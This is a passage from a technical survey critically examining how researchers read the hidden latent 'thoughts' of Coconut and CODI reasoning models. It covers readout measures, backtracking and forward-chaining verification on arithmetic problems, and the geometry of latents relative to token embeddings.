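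A second experiment is less convincing because most of its decline in accuracy probably comes from depth rather than width. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept the total size at about 15 million parameters and made the models deeper and narrower, from two layers of width 768 to twelve layers of width 320. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 72.4%, which they attribute to the reduced width. But width hardly affected the accuracy of the deep models. In repeated runs at width 768, the twelve-layer models scored 71.7%, compared with 72.4% at width 320, and the eight-layer models scored 83.4%, compared with 81.6% at width 384.

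Width can't explain the fine-tuned result either, because GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, as do the two-layer models whose latents hold several nodes.

### Pretraining as an explanation

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining is responsible. A model that has learned to predict the next word commits to a single token in its last layers, and they find the same behaviour when they give pretrained models mixtures of token embeddings as input. Latent readouts are concentrated on a few tokens at every layer of fine-tuned GPT-2 but stay more spread out in the two-layer model trained from scratch.

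One of their experiments complicates this explanation. They trained a two-layer model to write its steps before training it with latents, and its readouts still split the probability between the correct next node and its neighbours. They accept that learning to predict words can't be the only cause, though training on fewer than 20,000 graph problems is a much weaker influence than GPT-2's pretraining on web text.

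The fine-tuned and from-scratch models also differ in depth, vocabulary and loss. Deep models trained from scratch often answer without using their latents too, so depth alone could explain part of the difference. Training a twelve-layer model twice with the same data and loss, once from random weights and once from GPT-2's, would isolate the effect of pretraining. So far, researchers have seen parallel search only in small models built for the task. In the pretrained models that they fine-tuned with Coconut, the evidence suggests that the models use the shortcut.

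### Recalled states and countries

Readouts of real-world entities are rare. The main example is the Qwen3-8B recall model, which has eight latents, and its results come from an unreviewed Hugging Face card. Each question gives a starting point and a rule, then asks for the end point after two to eight steps. For US states, the rule is to move to the alphabetically first neighbour not yet visited. The map isn't in the question, so the model has to recall the borders. The developers chose only single-token names so that names split across tokens can't confuse the readout.

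On one walk from Florida to Arkansas, Arkansas is among the top five tokens of the later latents. The card describes the latents as holding the end of the walk rather than each step. In the CODI models trained on arithmetic, by contrast, the latents hold intermediate values but not the answer.

The card's own tests suggest memorisation, which would explain the difference, because a model that has memorised a walk doesn't need the intermediate states. Those states could also be present in lower layers, or too far down the list to notice. A single published example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

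The final answer also dominates the readout of fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA, but the two models depend on their latents to very different degrees. Without latents, the recall model's accuracy on state borders falls from 100% to 6%, while GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA doesn't change. The effect also varies by subject within the recall model, which still scores 67% on months and nearly 100% on compass points and musical notes without latents. Finding only the final answer in the latents therefore doesn't show whether the model needs them.

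For stricter tests, the card recommends a companion model that follows pointers through a random table printed in each question. This leaves nothing to memorise, so the model's latents would be a better place to look for intermediate entities.

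## Measuring how much can be read

To measure how often reading a latent works, researchers must define success and count it over a whole test set. They have used at least three measures, and the percentages are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Token share | latents whose top token has a clear role in the solution |
| Value share | intermediate values that appear among the top-k tokens of some latent |
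| Trace share | problems where every number in a solution appears, in a possible order |

Three of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's printed readouts show how far the measures can differ on the same problem.

| Problem and model | Token share | Value share | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurts, CODI on GPT-2 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 | only if numbers in the question count |
| Crosswords, Coconut on GPT-2 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 2 | yes |
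| Crabs, Coconut on GPT-2 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 3 | no |

The yogurt problem has the highest token share only because CODI repeats the value 15 at three latents. The crossword readout has a lower token share but contains more of the solution, because the numbers used in each step rank below the top token.

Nobody appears to have published the token share for a whole test set. Shen and colleagues call the latents between CODI's intermediate results "seemingly meaningless" but don't count them. In the six readouts for Walt's walks, the yogurts, the medals, the crosswords, the crabs and Bailey's allowance, the top token is a number from the model's solution at 20 of 42 latents, but six hand-picked problems are a poor basis for an estimate. A proper count would also need a rule for whether formatting tokens are meaningful. A closing bracket after a result could reasonably count as meaningful, because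 the written trace would have one at that point.

### Intermediate values in the top five

Shen and colleagues measured the value share for CODI, probably the GPT-2 version. For the problems that the model answered correctly, they decoded the top five tokens of each latent and compared them with the intermediate results in the gold trace.

| Total steps | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the gold trace | 97.1% | 83.9% | 75.0% |

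The step counts seem to leave out the final step. The paper describes the first column as problems with one intermediate result, and it labels the Walt problem as two steps although its trace has three equations. If so, a problem in the last column would have four equations and three intermediate results.

The paper calls the percentages accuracies but doesn't specify whether they count single values or whole problems. If they count single values, CODI's latents contain three quarters of the intermediate values in the longest problems. If a problem counts only when all its values match, the rate for single values is higher, about 91% for problems with either two or three values, assuming that misses are independent.

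There is also no random baseline. Seven latents with five tokens each give up to 35 chances to match, and small numbers are common in school arithmetic. Chance is unlikely to explain the 97.1%, but it could account for an unknown part of the 75.0%.

### A search that starts from the answer

Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured the trace share with a backtracking search, which starts from the answer and looks for the numbers that lead to it. It uses the top ten tokens at each position and works as follows:

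1. Draw the gold trace as a graph, with an arrow from each number in a calculation to the result. If a later step uses that result, the two steps share a node.
2. Check that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens at the position where the model answers. If it isn't, stop.
3. List the numbers that go into the last step.
4. Go through the latents from last to first. When a latent contains a number on the list, cross the number off. If that number is itself the result of a step, add the numbers that go into that step.
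5. Count the trace as found once the search has located all the numbers that the solution starts from.

The search for a step's inputs covers only the latents before the one that holds the result, so a number that appears too late to have contributed doesn't count.

In the crossword problem, the search starts from 70 and looks for 30 and 40. It finds 30 at latent 5, which adds 10 and 3 to the numbers to find, and 40 at latent 4, which adds 5 and 8. It then finds 5 and 8 at latent 3, and 3 and 10 at latent 0, which completes the trace.

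There are two ways to make the search more lenient. One is to accept other solutions, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe took from a dataset called MultiChain GSM8k-Aug. Each problem then has between one and ten accepted traces, with a median of five. The other is to count numbers in the question as already found, since the model can attend to them directly. For the crossword problem, the search then has to find only 30 and 40.

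They ran the search on 1,194 of the 1,319 test problems, leaving out those where the last step of the gold trace doesn't give the correct answer. The first three rows below cover correct answers only, and a dash marks a figure missing from the paper's text.

| Search | Coconut on GPT-2 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold trace, latents only | 54% | – |
| Any accepted trace, latents only | 65% | 8% to 17% |
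| Any accepted trace, question numbers allowed | 93% | 65% to 71% |
| The same search on wrong answers | 24% to 36% across all four models | |
| Traces from other problems | 2% to 8% across all four models | |

The other three models, Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B and both CODI models, score low without question numbers because their latents generally hold the results of steps but not the inputs. A search that must find every input in the latents therefore nearly always fails.

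Allowing question numbers makes sense for these models, but it makes the test much easier. A correct two-step problem then usually passes if a single intermediate value appears anywhere in seven lists of ten tokens, so the trace share is almost the same as the value share. A correct one-step problem whose numbers are all in the question passes whatever its latents contain. The 93% for Coconut on GPT-2 therefore falls well short of showing that the model's whole reasoning is readable 93% of the time. The 65% from latents alone is closer to a measure of how often the whole reasoning is readable.

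The percentages also leave out most of Coconut's answers. On GPT-2 it solved 401 of the 1,194 problems, so 93% of those is about 373 problems, or 31% of the full set.

### How hard is it to pass by chance?

The table's last row shows the random-trace baseline, a search for five traces from other problems. The baseline stays low even when question numbers are allowed, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that the top ten tokens are not broad enough to contain arbitrary traces.

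That conclusion seems right, but the comparison favours the gold trace. When the model answers correctly, the gold trace automatically passes the check on the final answer, and most of its starting numbers are in the question. If the search treats a random trace the same way, that trace has to match an unrelated answer and starting numbers from a different question, so it can fail on either even if all its intermediate values are present. A stricter baseline would keep the problem's own question numbers and answer and replace only the intermediate values with those from another problem. The rate would probably be higher than 2% to 8%, especially for two-step problems, where one match would be enough.

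The comparison between right and wrong answers has a similar problem. The search looks for the correct solution even when the model gave a wrong answer, so it can succeed only if the correct answer ranks in the top ten at the answer position. This happens about half the time.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with the correct one in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 401 | 793 | 369 (46.5%) |
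| CODI, GPT-2 | 519 | 675 | 337 (49.9%) |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 435 | 759 | 425 (56.0%) |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 683 | 511 | 275 (53.8%) |

About half of the wrong answers therefore fail before the search reaches a latent, while no correct answer does. Among the wrong answers that pass this check, the search finds a gold trace in between 43% (24 out of 56) and 77% (36 out of 46.5) of cases, depending on which rates belong to which model. The corresponding range for correct answers is 65% to 93%, so the difference in what the latents contain is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

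Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that when the search finds a gold trace but the model answers incorrectly, a wrong solution is more prominent in the readout. In Bailey's allowance problem, for example, the search finds the gold trace even though the model's answer of 140 ranks above the correct 60. Finding a gold trace therefore doesn't mean that the model followed it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say this is also true when the answer is correct, because the search shows that the numbers are present but not that the model uses them.

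### Why the search misses some correct answers

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked at failed searches for Coconut on GPT-2 and found more ordinary explanations than the possibility that the model reached its answer in a way people can't read. They illustrate these explanations with three problems that the model answered correctly.

In the crab problem, the model seems to skip the gold trace's 76 and add all three people's crabs at the end. MultiChain doesn't include this solution because its alternatives always have the same number of steps as the original, and this one has three steps instead of four. Listing every valid solution would prevent such omissions, but that is usually impractical.

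The search fails on the watermelon problem because of notation. It requires the 100 in 30/100, but the readout contains only the 30. If the 30 stands for 30%, the readout also contains the rest of the solution.

The recycling problem is harder to explain. Grayson gets two cents for a can and three for a bottle, and she uses three cans and five bottles a week. The question is how much she earns in four weeks. The gold trace is:

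2 × 3 = 6
3 × 5 = 15
6 + 15 = 21
21 × 4 = 84

The readout contains everything except 21. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may do the last two steps together, as (6 + 15) × 4. Alternatively, the model may hold 21 at the last latent in a form that the output layer turns into 210 and 2100, which both appear there. The second explanation is less convincing because GPT-2 has a single token for 21. In the crossword problem, 300 also appears at the latent that holds 30, but 30 ranks first. If the recycling readout worked the same way, 21 should rank above 210.

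From these cases, they argue that the search gives a lower bound on how much of the model's reasoning is readable. The search does miss valid solutions, but it also accepts false ones, because a number can appear in a top-ten list by coincidence and a 5 counts as a match for 0.5. The three examples come from the model with the highest score. With question numbers allowed, the search fails on only about 28 of that model's correct answers. It fails on 29% to 35% of the other three models' correct answers, and the printed examples don't show whether the same explanations apply to those failures.

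### Longer solutions

Success falls with the length of the solution, mostly beyond three steps. These figures again cover correct answers with question numbers allowed:

| Model | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 99% | 38% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 85% | 20% |

A five-step solution normally has four intermediate values to find instead of one, so some decline is inevitable. But if Coconut's latents held each value with the same 99% probability, independently of the others, the search would still succeed on 96% of five-step problems. For CODI, the same calculation gives 52%. The observed rates would require the chance of finding each value to drop to about 79% for Coconut and 67% for CODI.

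Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpret this decline as a limit on how long a trace the models can maintain. For Coconut on GPT-2, the training schedule may contribute, since it assigns two latents to each of the first three steps and none to later ones. But CODI also declines without such a schedule, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation. Longer problems also offer more opportunities to merge steps, as in the crab problem, and the search counts each merged step as a failure because it can't distinguish a value the model lost from one it never needed.

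The 85% for CODI on two-step problems is lower than the 97.1% that Shen and colleagues report for problems with one intermediate value, even though the two groups of problems should be similar and the search covers ten tokens instead of five. This is probably because the search also has to find the starting numbers. Some of these don't appear in the question in the form used in the gold trace, such as the 100 in a percentage or the 2 in "twice". CODI's latents rarely hold inputs, so the search fails on such a problem even when the intermediate value is there. Coconut's latents on GPT-2 often hold inputs, which fits its 99%.

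### Forward chaining without a gold trace

Backtracking needs a known solution, so it can't show what a model did when it followed a different one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, which proposes steps from the readout and tests each one by changing the question.

At each latent and at the answer position, the method takes the highest-ranked integer in the top ten as the result of a step. It then collects the numbers that could have produced this result: the numbers in the question, the top integer at each earlier latent, and all the integers in the top ten of one earlier latent. That latent is the previous one for Coconut and the one two places back for CODI, which matches the usual spacing between values in each model. The method combines these numbers in every possible group of two or three, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division,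 and keeps the combinations that give the step's result.

Finding a combination that works is easy, so the evidence has to come from the checks. With three numbers from the question and ten from an earlier latent, there are more than 27,000 ways to combine three of them with two operators, though many are equivalent.

For each candidate step, the method makes three new versions of the question, each with one number changed. For each version, it calculates what the step's result should become, runs the model again, and looks at the top integer at the same latent. The check passes if that integer matches the prediction. The method first tests candidates that use numbers from the question or results from verified steps, and it tests simpler candidates before more complex ones.

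Finally, the method starts at the step that produces the model's answer and works back through the steps that feed into it. The trace counts as verified only if every step in it has passed the required number of checks (one, two or three).

### The medals problem, step by step

Dilgren and Wiegreffe demonstrate forward chaining on the medals problem (22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39, 39 × 10 = 390), which CODI on Llama 3.2 1B answers correctly.

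Latent 0 has no integer in its top ten, so there is nothing to explain. Latent 1 has 39, but no combination of the available numbers gives 39 at this point, so the method moves on. Latent 2 has 17, which has two candidate explanations: 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.

| Candidate | Change to the question | Predicted | Readout at latent 2 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | pass |
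| 5 + 22 − 10 | 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | fail |
| 5 + 22 − 10 | 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | fail |
| 22 − 5 | 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | pass |
| 22 − 5 | 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 16 | pass |
| 22 − 5 | 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | pass |

Changing 22 shifts both candidates' results by the same amount, so only changing 5, which one formula adds and the other subtracts, can distinguish them. If the method requires only one passed check, it can therefore accept a wrong formula that it tries first. Passing three checks is much stronger evidence, provided that the changes cover every number in the formula, as they do here.

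At latent 4, the step 22 + 17 = 39 passes all three checks, but this result depends on which changes the method happens to make. When 5 becomes 6, the step should give 38. The readout published for that change has 40 at latent 4, so the three checks must have used other changes.

At the answer position, 39 × 10 = 390 passes two of the three checks. The full trace therefore counts as verified if each step must pass only one or two checks, but not if each must pass all three.

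The trace passes verification but doesn't explain the 39 at latent 1. A verified trace can therefore give a consistent account of some latents while leaving out an earlier one that seems to hold one of the same values.

### How many traces pass the checks

Forward chaining requires single-token numbers that all differ, one definite result for each step, and a small, known set of possible operators. Each step must also depend on at least one number in the question, because otherwise there is nothing to change. Because the values must differ, the method is hard to use on logic tasks, where many steps may have the same result, such as "True".

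The 460 test problems that meet these conditions gave the following results for Coconut on GPT-2, counting only its correct answers:

| Checks that each step must pass | Problems with a verified trace |
|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 67% |

The 67% is the most informative figure because a wrong formula can easily pass one check. It may underestimate how often the proposed steps are right, since the model can also fail a check by making an arithmetic mistake on the changed question. For example, CODI answered 367 instead of 370 in the version with 21 medals.

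Among the other models, moving from GPT-2 to Llama changes the rate by at most 8 points for CODI but lowers it by up to 49 points for Coconut. At the setting with the largest drop, the rate for Llama Coconut is somewhere between 18% and 44%. This model also loses the least accuracy when averages replace its latents. If it does much of its computation outside the latents, we would expect fewer of its steps to appear in the readout. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe the overall success rate on correct answers as a "majority" in their abstract but as "nearly a majority" in their results.

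Wrong answers have verified traces much less often than correct ones, with a gap of as much as 62 points for Coconut on GPT-2. The authors suggest that the model skips steps on these problems and so is more likely to miscalculate. They add that a missing trace could serve as a warning that an answer is unreliable.

Part of the gap may come from the method itself. A check passes only if the model handles the changed question the same way as the original and calculates the new result correctly. A model that failed on the original is probably less dependable on slightly changed versions too. An arithmetic slip such as 367 may also match no formula, which leaves no last step to start from. But if Coconut always added in problems like Bailey's, its step 100 + 40 = 140 could pass every check, and forward chaining would show the wrong solution that the model followed. Backtracking can't do this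 because it only looks for correct solutions.

Forward chaining has no random baseline like the one for backtracking. The changed questions provide some control, since a number that appears by coincidence is unlikely to change as predicted three times. One could measure the rate of false matches directly by running the same checks on formulas that fit the original result but use the wrong numbers, like 5 + 22 − 10.

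### Reading the top token in order

A later test in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) gives much lower numbers. The paper proposes a different kind of latent reasoning model, which turns random noise into a block of vectors over several small steps. To compare it with older methods, Ouali et al. read Coconut and CODI models based on Llama 3.2 1B through the output layer, keeping only the top token of each latent. A problem counts if all the intermediate results of the gold trace appear in the right order. Llama splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, so for these only the first token has to match.

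| Model | All values in order | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| CODI | 38.5% | 0.1% |
| Coconut | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| PCCoT | 7.8% | 0.2% |
| Direct answers, six pauses | 3.8% | 0.3% |

PCCoT, a related method, updates a whole block of latents together instead of producing them one at a time. The last row shows a model trained only to answer directly. Ouali and colleagues gave it six extra positions before the answer and read them in the same way.

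This test therefore has two baselines, and the direct-answer model is the more useful one. Random values almost never match. In the direct-answer model, which wasn't trained to reason in steps, the right values appear in order 3.8% of the time. CODI and Coconut are both well above that, so their readouts contain something that comes from training on latent reasoning. But the direct-answer model also never learned to write equations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the latents from the effect of learning to write steps.

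Ouali and colleagues used the Coconut checkpoint that Dilgren and Wiegreffe had trained, so the two tests can be compared on the same model. It scores very differently on them.

| Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B | Backtracking search | Ordered reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per latent | 10 | 1 |
| Problems in the count | correct answers among 1,194 | all 1,319 |
| Accepted solutions | gold trace and alternatives | gold trace only |
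| Required order | each number before its result | same order as the gold trace |
| Success rate | 65% to 71% | 19.1% |

The choice of problems accounts for some of the difference. If every success in the ordered test fell on a correctly answered problem, the success rate among those problems would be 53% for Coconut, which answers 36.0% of the test problems correctly, and 69% for CODI, which answers 55.6% correctly. The real rates cannot be higher and are probably lower, because CODI's intermediate values often appear even when its answer is wrong.

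The remaining difference comes from the stricter matching. A value in second place, just below a formatting marker, counts in the search but not in the ordered test. The ordered test also requires the values to appear in the expected order. In the crossword problem, a model could correctly work out the sudoku time before the crossword time, but the test would count this as a failure because the values would appear as 40 and 30 instead of 30 and 40.

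Ouali and colleagues report 46.0% and 48.6% for two versions of their own model, but these numbers aren't directly comparable with CODI's 38.5%. Their model has a separate three-billion-parameter decoder trained to turn its vectors into written steps, while CODI's output layer has no training for that task. As they note, the decoder can turn a slightly inaccurate vector into a well-formed solution, so their scores reflect the decoder as well as the vectors. Their test is also stricter in one way, because the decoded text must contain every complete number, including the final answer.

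### Comparing latents with written steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, study Coconut and CODI models with three to eight billion parameters. They compare latents with the hidden states that a model produces when it writes out its steps, rather than looking for particular numbers. For each written step, they take the last-layer hidden state at the end of the step. They then use a rule of thumb to choose a small group of neighbouring latents that should correspond to that step, and average those latents.

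They compare the two sets of vectors in three ways. One is linear centred kernel alignment, which measures whether problems that lie close together in one set also lie close together in the other. It ignores rotations and overall scale, so it can be high even if the latents and the written steps point in completely different directions. They report strong alignment, but their results table has no baseline for this score. Some alignment is likely even without reasoning in the latents, because both sets of vectors come after the same question and probably reflect its content.

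For the second comparison, they train a linear map to turn each averaged latent into the hidden state of the matching written step. The map raises the cosine similarity by 0.61 compared with leaving the latents unchanged, which is a real baseline but easy to beat. Their plot shows the latents and the written steps in separate clusters before the mapping, so a map can raise the similarity a lot by moving one cluster onto the other, without recovering anything about the individual problem. Training the map on latents paired with steps from the wrong problems would show how much of the gain comes from this shift.

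The third comparison is the closest to an ordinary readout. Chang and colleagues put the averaged latents through the final normalisation and the output layer, and report a top-1 token accuracy of 0.38 against the tokens of the written step. In the results table they describe this as better than random but give no figure for random. A token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary would almost never match, so doing better than that means little. Always guessing the most common token could score well above zero, because written steps on arithmetic problems consist largely of digits, operators and brackets.

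The 0.38 describes averages of several latents, so it also can't stand in for the missing token share. In many CODI readouts, a latent that holds a number sits next to one that holds punctuation. Averaging the two could hide a number that is easy to read at its own position, or let a bracket count as a match when neither latent holds the right value.

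## When latents lie far from any token embedding

A model that writes out its steps feeds back the embedding of a real token, so its next input is one of 50,257 points in GPT-2 or 128,256 in Llama 3.2. Coconut and CODI have no such limit, and their latents can drift away from the token embeddings in direction or length. There is little evidence that latents unlike any token are hard to read as tokens, although one would expect them to be. Researchers have hardly measured drift in Coconut and CODI, and the logit lens doesn't need a latent to be near an embedding.

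### Span, hull and distance

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues separate three kinds of reasoning by the points that each can feed back. Written reasoning can use only the token embeddings $e_v$. Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training, feeds back a weighted average of embeddings:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_v \alpha_v e_v, \qquad \alpha_v \ge 0, \qquad \sum_v \alpha_v = 1$$

All such averages form the convex hull of the embeddings, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every embedding. Coconut and CODI can feed back any point in the input space, including points outside this hull.

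A drifting latent usually still lies within the vocabulary's span, because the span usually covers the whole input space. The span contains every weighted sum of embeddings, including sums with negative weights. In GPT-2, 768 linearly independent embeddings are enough to span the input space, and the table has more than 50,000 embeddings. Even the longer latent in the two-dimensional example, (6, 1.5), is exactly 6 times "8" plus 1.5 times "the". Calculating the rank of a given model's embedding table would show whether its embeddings span the whole space.

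A weighted average of token embeddings can't be longer than the longest of them, so a latent longer than every token embedding must lie outside their convex hull. But a latent inside the hull can also be far from every token. For example, the average of four perpendicular embeddings of length 1 has length 0.5. Its cosine with each of the four is 0.5, and its distance from each is 0.87.

Drift therefore has to mean a large distance from the nearest token, an unusual length or an unusual direction.

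### Four measurements

Let $z$ be the vector that the next position receives. In Coconut this is the normalised hidden state $h$, and in CODI it is $q$, the output of the small network. The first three measurements use $z$, and the last uses the readout of $h$, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$.

| Measurement | Formula | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cosine | $\max_v \cos(z, e_v)$ | a token's highest cosine with any other token |
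| Length ratio | $\lVert z \rVert \,/\, \text{median}_v \lVert e_v \rVert$ | the same ratio for real tokens |
| Nearest-token distance | $\min_v \lVert z - e_v \rVert$ | a token's distance to its nearest other token |
| Readout entropy | $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$ | entropy where the model writes a step |

A latent's highest cosine with any token embedding needs a baseline, because even a random vector has a nearest token. If the embeddings pointed in independent random directions, a random vector's highest cosine would be about 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.10 in Llama 3.2 1B. Real embeddings aren't independent, so the actual values will differ. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) calculates the cosine between every pair of input embeddings in several common models. The same calculation on the model under study shows how close its tokens usually are to their nearest neighbours. A highest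 cosine of 0.4 would be low for a latent if most tokens had a neighbour at 0.7, but unremarkable if most had none above 0.4.

Distance mixes direction with length. If the latent is $r$ times as long as its nearest token's embedding and has cosine $c$ with it, the distance in units of that embedding's length is

$$\sqrt{1 + r^2 - 2rc}$$

A latent that points in the same direction as the embedding of "8" but is three times as long lies two embedding lengths away from it. The embedding of an unrelated token, equal in length to that of "8" and at right angles to it, is only 1.41 lengths away. Yet the first layer normalises its input, so the model could process the long latent much as it processes "8". Reporting direction and length separately is therefore better than reporting only the distance.

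Normalisation also limits how much a latent's length can drift. Without its learned gain and bias, GPT-2's final normalisation gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The gain and bias change that figure but don't remove the limit, and the same holds for CODI's small network. A length ratio far from 1 is therefore more likely to be a constant feature of the model than to build up over six latents.

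The readout's entropy, measured here in nats, is 0 when one token has all the probability and 10.8 when every token in GPT-2's vocabulary is equally likely. It doesn't measure the latent's position.

### The few published distances

Nobody appears to have published the highest cosine, the length ratio or the nearest-token distance for Coconut or CODI latents. The closest figures come from *SIM-CoT* (2025), which introduces step-by-step supervision for models of this kind and reports the average distance from the latents to the vocabulary centre. This distance is 36.20 with one latent and falls to about 28 as the number of latents rises to five. It is 39.39 in a five-latent training run that failed, and 29.80 with the added supervision.

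A latent's distance from the centre doesn't determine its distance from the nearest token, so a latent near the centre can still be far from every token. The lower distances therefore can't establish that latents stay close enough to the vocabulary to keep their meaning, though *SIM-CoT* takes them as a sign of this. Distance from the centre is also a poor warning of failure on its own, because the one-latent model is almost as far out as the failed run.

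*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares token embeddings with last-layer hidden states, which Coconut feeds back as inputs. The two groups have different means and variances. They also separate clearly in a plot from principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces the vectors to the few directions in which they vary most. Pretraining fits the lowest layers only to token embeddings, and Deng and colleagues suggest that feeding in hidden states makes training unstable and may explain Coconut's weaker results.

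*Do Latent Tokens Think?* reports a similar plot for Coconut models with seven to eight billion parameters. The latents overlap with the vocabulary embeddings before the reasoning passes and lie far from them afterwards. The initial overlap may mean very little. According to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, the Coconut code first fills each latent position with the embedding of a placeholder token, then overwrites it with a hidden state. A plot made before the overwriting would show the placeholder's embedding among other token embeddings.

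PCA plots also exaggerate some kinds of separation. If every latent were a token embedding plus the same fixed vector, the plot could show two distant clouds, even though subtracting that vector would recover every token exactly. Comparing each latent's highest cosine similarity to any token embedding before and after subtracting the average latent would distinguish a shared offset from a real loss of resemblance.

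### Distance does not prevent a readout

An ordinary language model's output layer predicts each token, such as "8", from a last-layer hidden state. According to Deng and colleagues, these states lie far from the token embeddings, but the output layer can still decode them because pretraining fits it to do so. Distance from the embeddings is therefore a problem for nearest-token decoding, whereas the logit lens requires latents to resemble the hidden states from which the model writes words.

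The two requirements need different comparisons. For the logit lens, the reference should be the same model's last-layer states at the positions of written numbers. This is easy with a CODI model, which can write out its steps as well as produce latents.

A latent can hold information that the logit lens doesn't show. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to a latent changes the score of token $v$ by $u_v \cdot \delta$, where $u_v$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If the rows span the whole space, every nonzero $\delta$ changes some score. But the change can be spread over thousands of tokens, with each score moving too little to alter the top ten. Dilgren and Wiegreffe list directions that match the vocabulary poorly as a limitation of their method.

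### Wide readouts and narrow ones

The clearest example of an unusual readout is from Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI model on Llama 3.2 1B, where it takes about 5,000 tokens to cover 90% of the probability, compared with ten tokens for their other arithmetic models. This could mean that its latents are less like words.

But the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. Suppose "8" has a probability of 80% and 10,000 other tokens share the remaining 20% equally. Covering 90% then takes 5,001 tokens, even though "8" is by far the most likely. The entropy is 2.3 nats, about the same as for ten equally likely tokens. Studies should report the top token's probability, the entropy and the 90% count, since any one of them alone can be misleading.

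Other results for the CODI model suggest that some tokens clearly rank above the rest in its readouts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe find that its intermediate results still tend to be the highest-ranked integers. CODI also did about twice as well as Coconut on this base model in Ouali and colleagues' ordered reading test. Coconut's distribution is narrower, so a more concentrated readout isn't necessarily more informative.

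Coconut's results with Llama are also weak evidence of drift. Verified traces are much rarer with Llama than with GPT-2, which might suggest that larger models use less word-like latents, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained the two models differently. On arithmetic, they trained the GPT-2 version for 50 epochs and replaced each written step with two latents, while they trained the Llama version for 10 epochs and replaced each step with one. The Llama version also reached only 35.7% accuracy, compared with 45.3% for the Coconut model that Shen and colleagues trained on the same base.

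The Llama version may also do more of its computation outside its latents, as the test with average latents suggested. To distinguish this explanation from drift, one could train Coconut on both base models with the same schedule, then compare the readouts only on problems where replacing the latents changes the answer.

### Latents that become alike

Latents can also become hard to read by converging on each other. In the failed run that *SIM-CoT* describes, the average distance between latents is 4.21, while their average distance from the vocabulary centre is 39.39. At those distances, two latents would differ in direction from the centre by only about 6 degrees. The paper concludes that the latents can no longer represent separate steps.

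*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) finds the same tendency in models that reason about images. Latents at the same position have a high cosine similarity across problems, and the latents within one problem become more alike as the model generates more of them. These models and their training differ from Coconut and CODI, so the result shows only that the problem also occurs outside arithmetic.

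Latents can be very similar to one another and still carry information about the problem. If every latent is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a problem-specific vector of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another, then any two latents have a cosine of 0.99, but the specific part could still determine the answer. CODI on GPT-2 does badly with average latents, so the part that varies between problems matters there, however small it may be. Subtracting the average latent at each position before computing the scores may make that part easier to see.

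A model's latents may also be similar because its answers hardly depend on them, so training does little to keep them distinct or readable. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* swapped latents between problems on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For Coconut on Llama 3 8B, the swap changed 17.9% of answers and accuracy stayed at about 61%. Swapping written steps changed 52.8% of answers and lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

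*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) measures how latents move from one position to the next in GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, using six latents on each of 8,792 GSM8K problems. CODI's latents fall into two dense groups, and consecutive moves point in roughly opposite directions. Alternating between two kinds of latent would produce this pattern, and CODI's readouts on GPT-2 do alternate between numbers and punctuation, so the two groups may be the number latents and the punctuation latents. Decoding a sample from each group would test this.

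Duraipandian and colleagues describe CODI as stable and Coconut as expanding. They interpret one jump in Coconut's movement as the model exploring several paths. Their measure is

$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A positive value means only that one move between latents was longer than the move before it. This could happen when a latent that decodes to a formatting marker is followed by one that decodes to a number. The measure also compares latents only with each other, so it can't show whether they are drifting away from tokens.

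### Does a latent act like its nearest token?

Drift would matter less if models treated each latent as its nearest token, because that token would still describe the next position's input. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) gives a minimal argument for this behavior. With the earlier text fixed, a transformer is a continuous function of its current input, so a small enough change to a token's embedding, such as that of "8", must produce nearly the same hidden state and therefore nearly the same predictions.

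Continuity doesn't determine how small the change has to be. The argument might hold only for changes much smaller than the gap between two tokens, in which case it wouldn't apply to a latent that is halfway to "9" or outside the hull.

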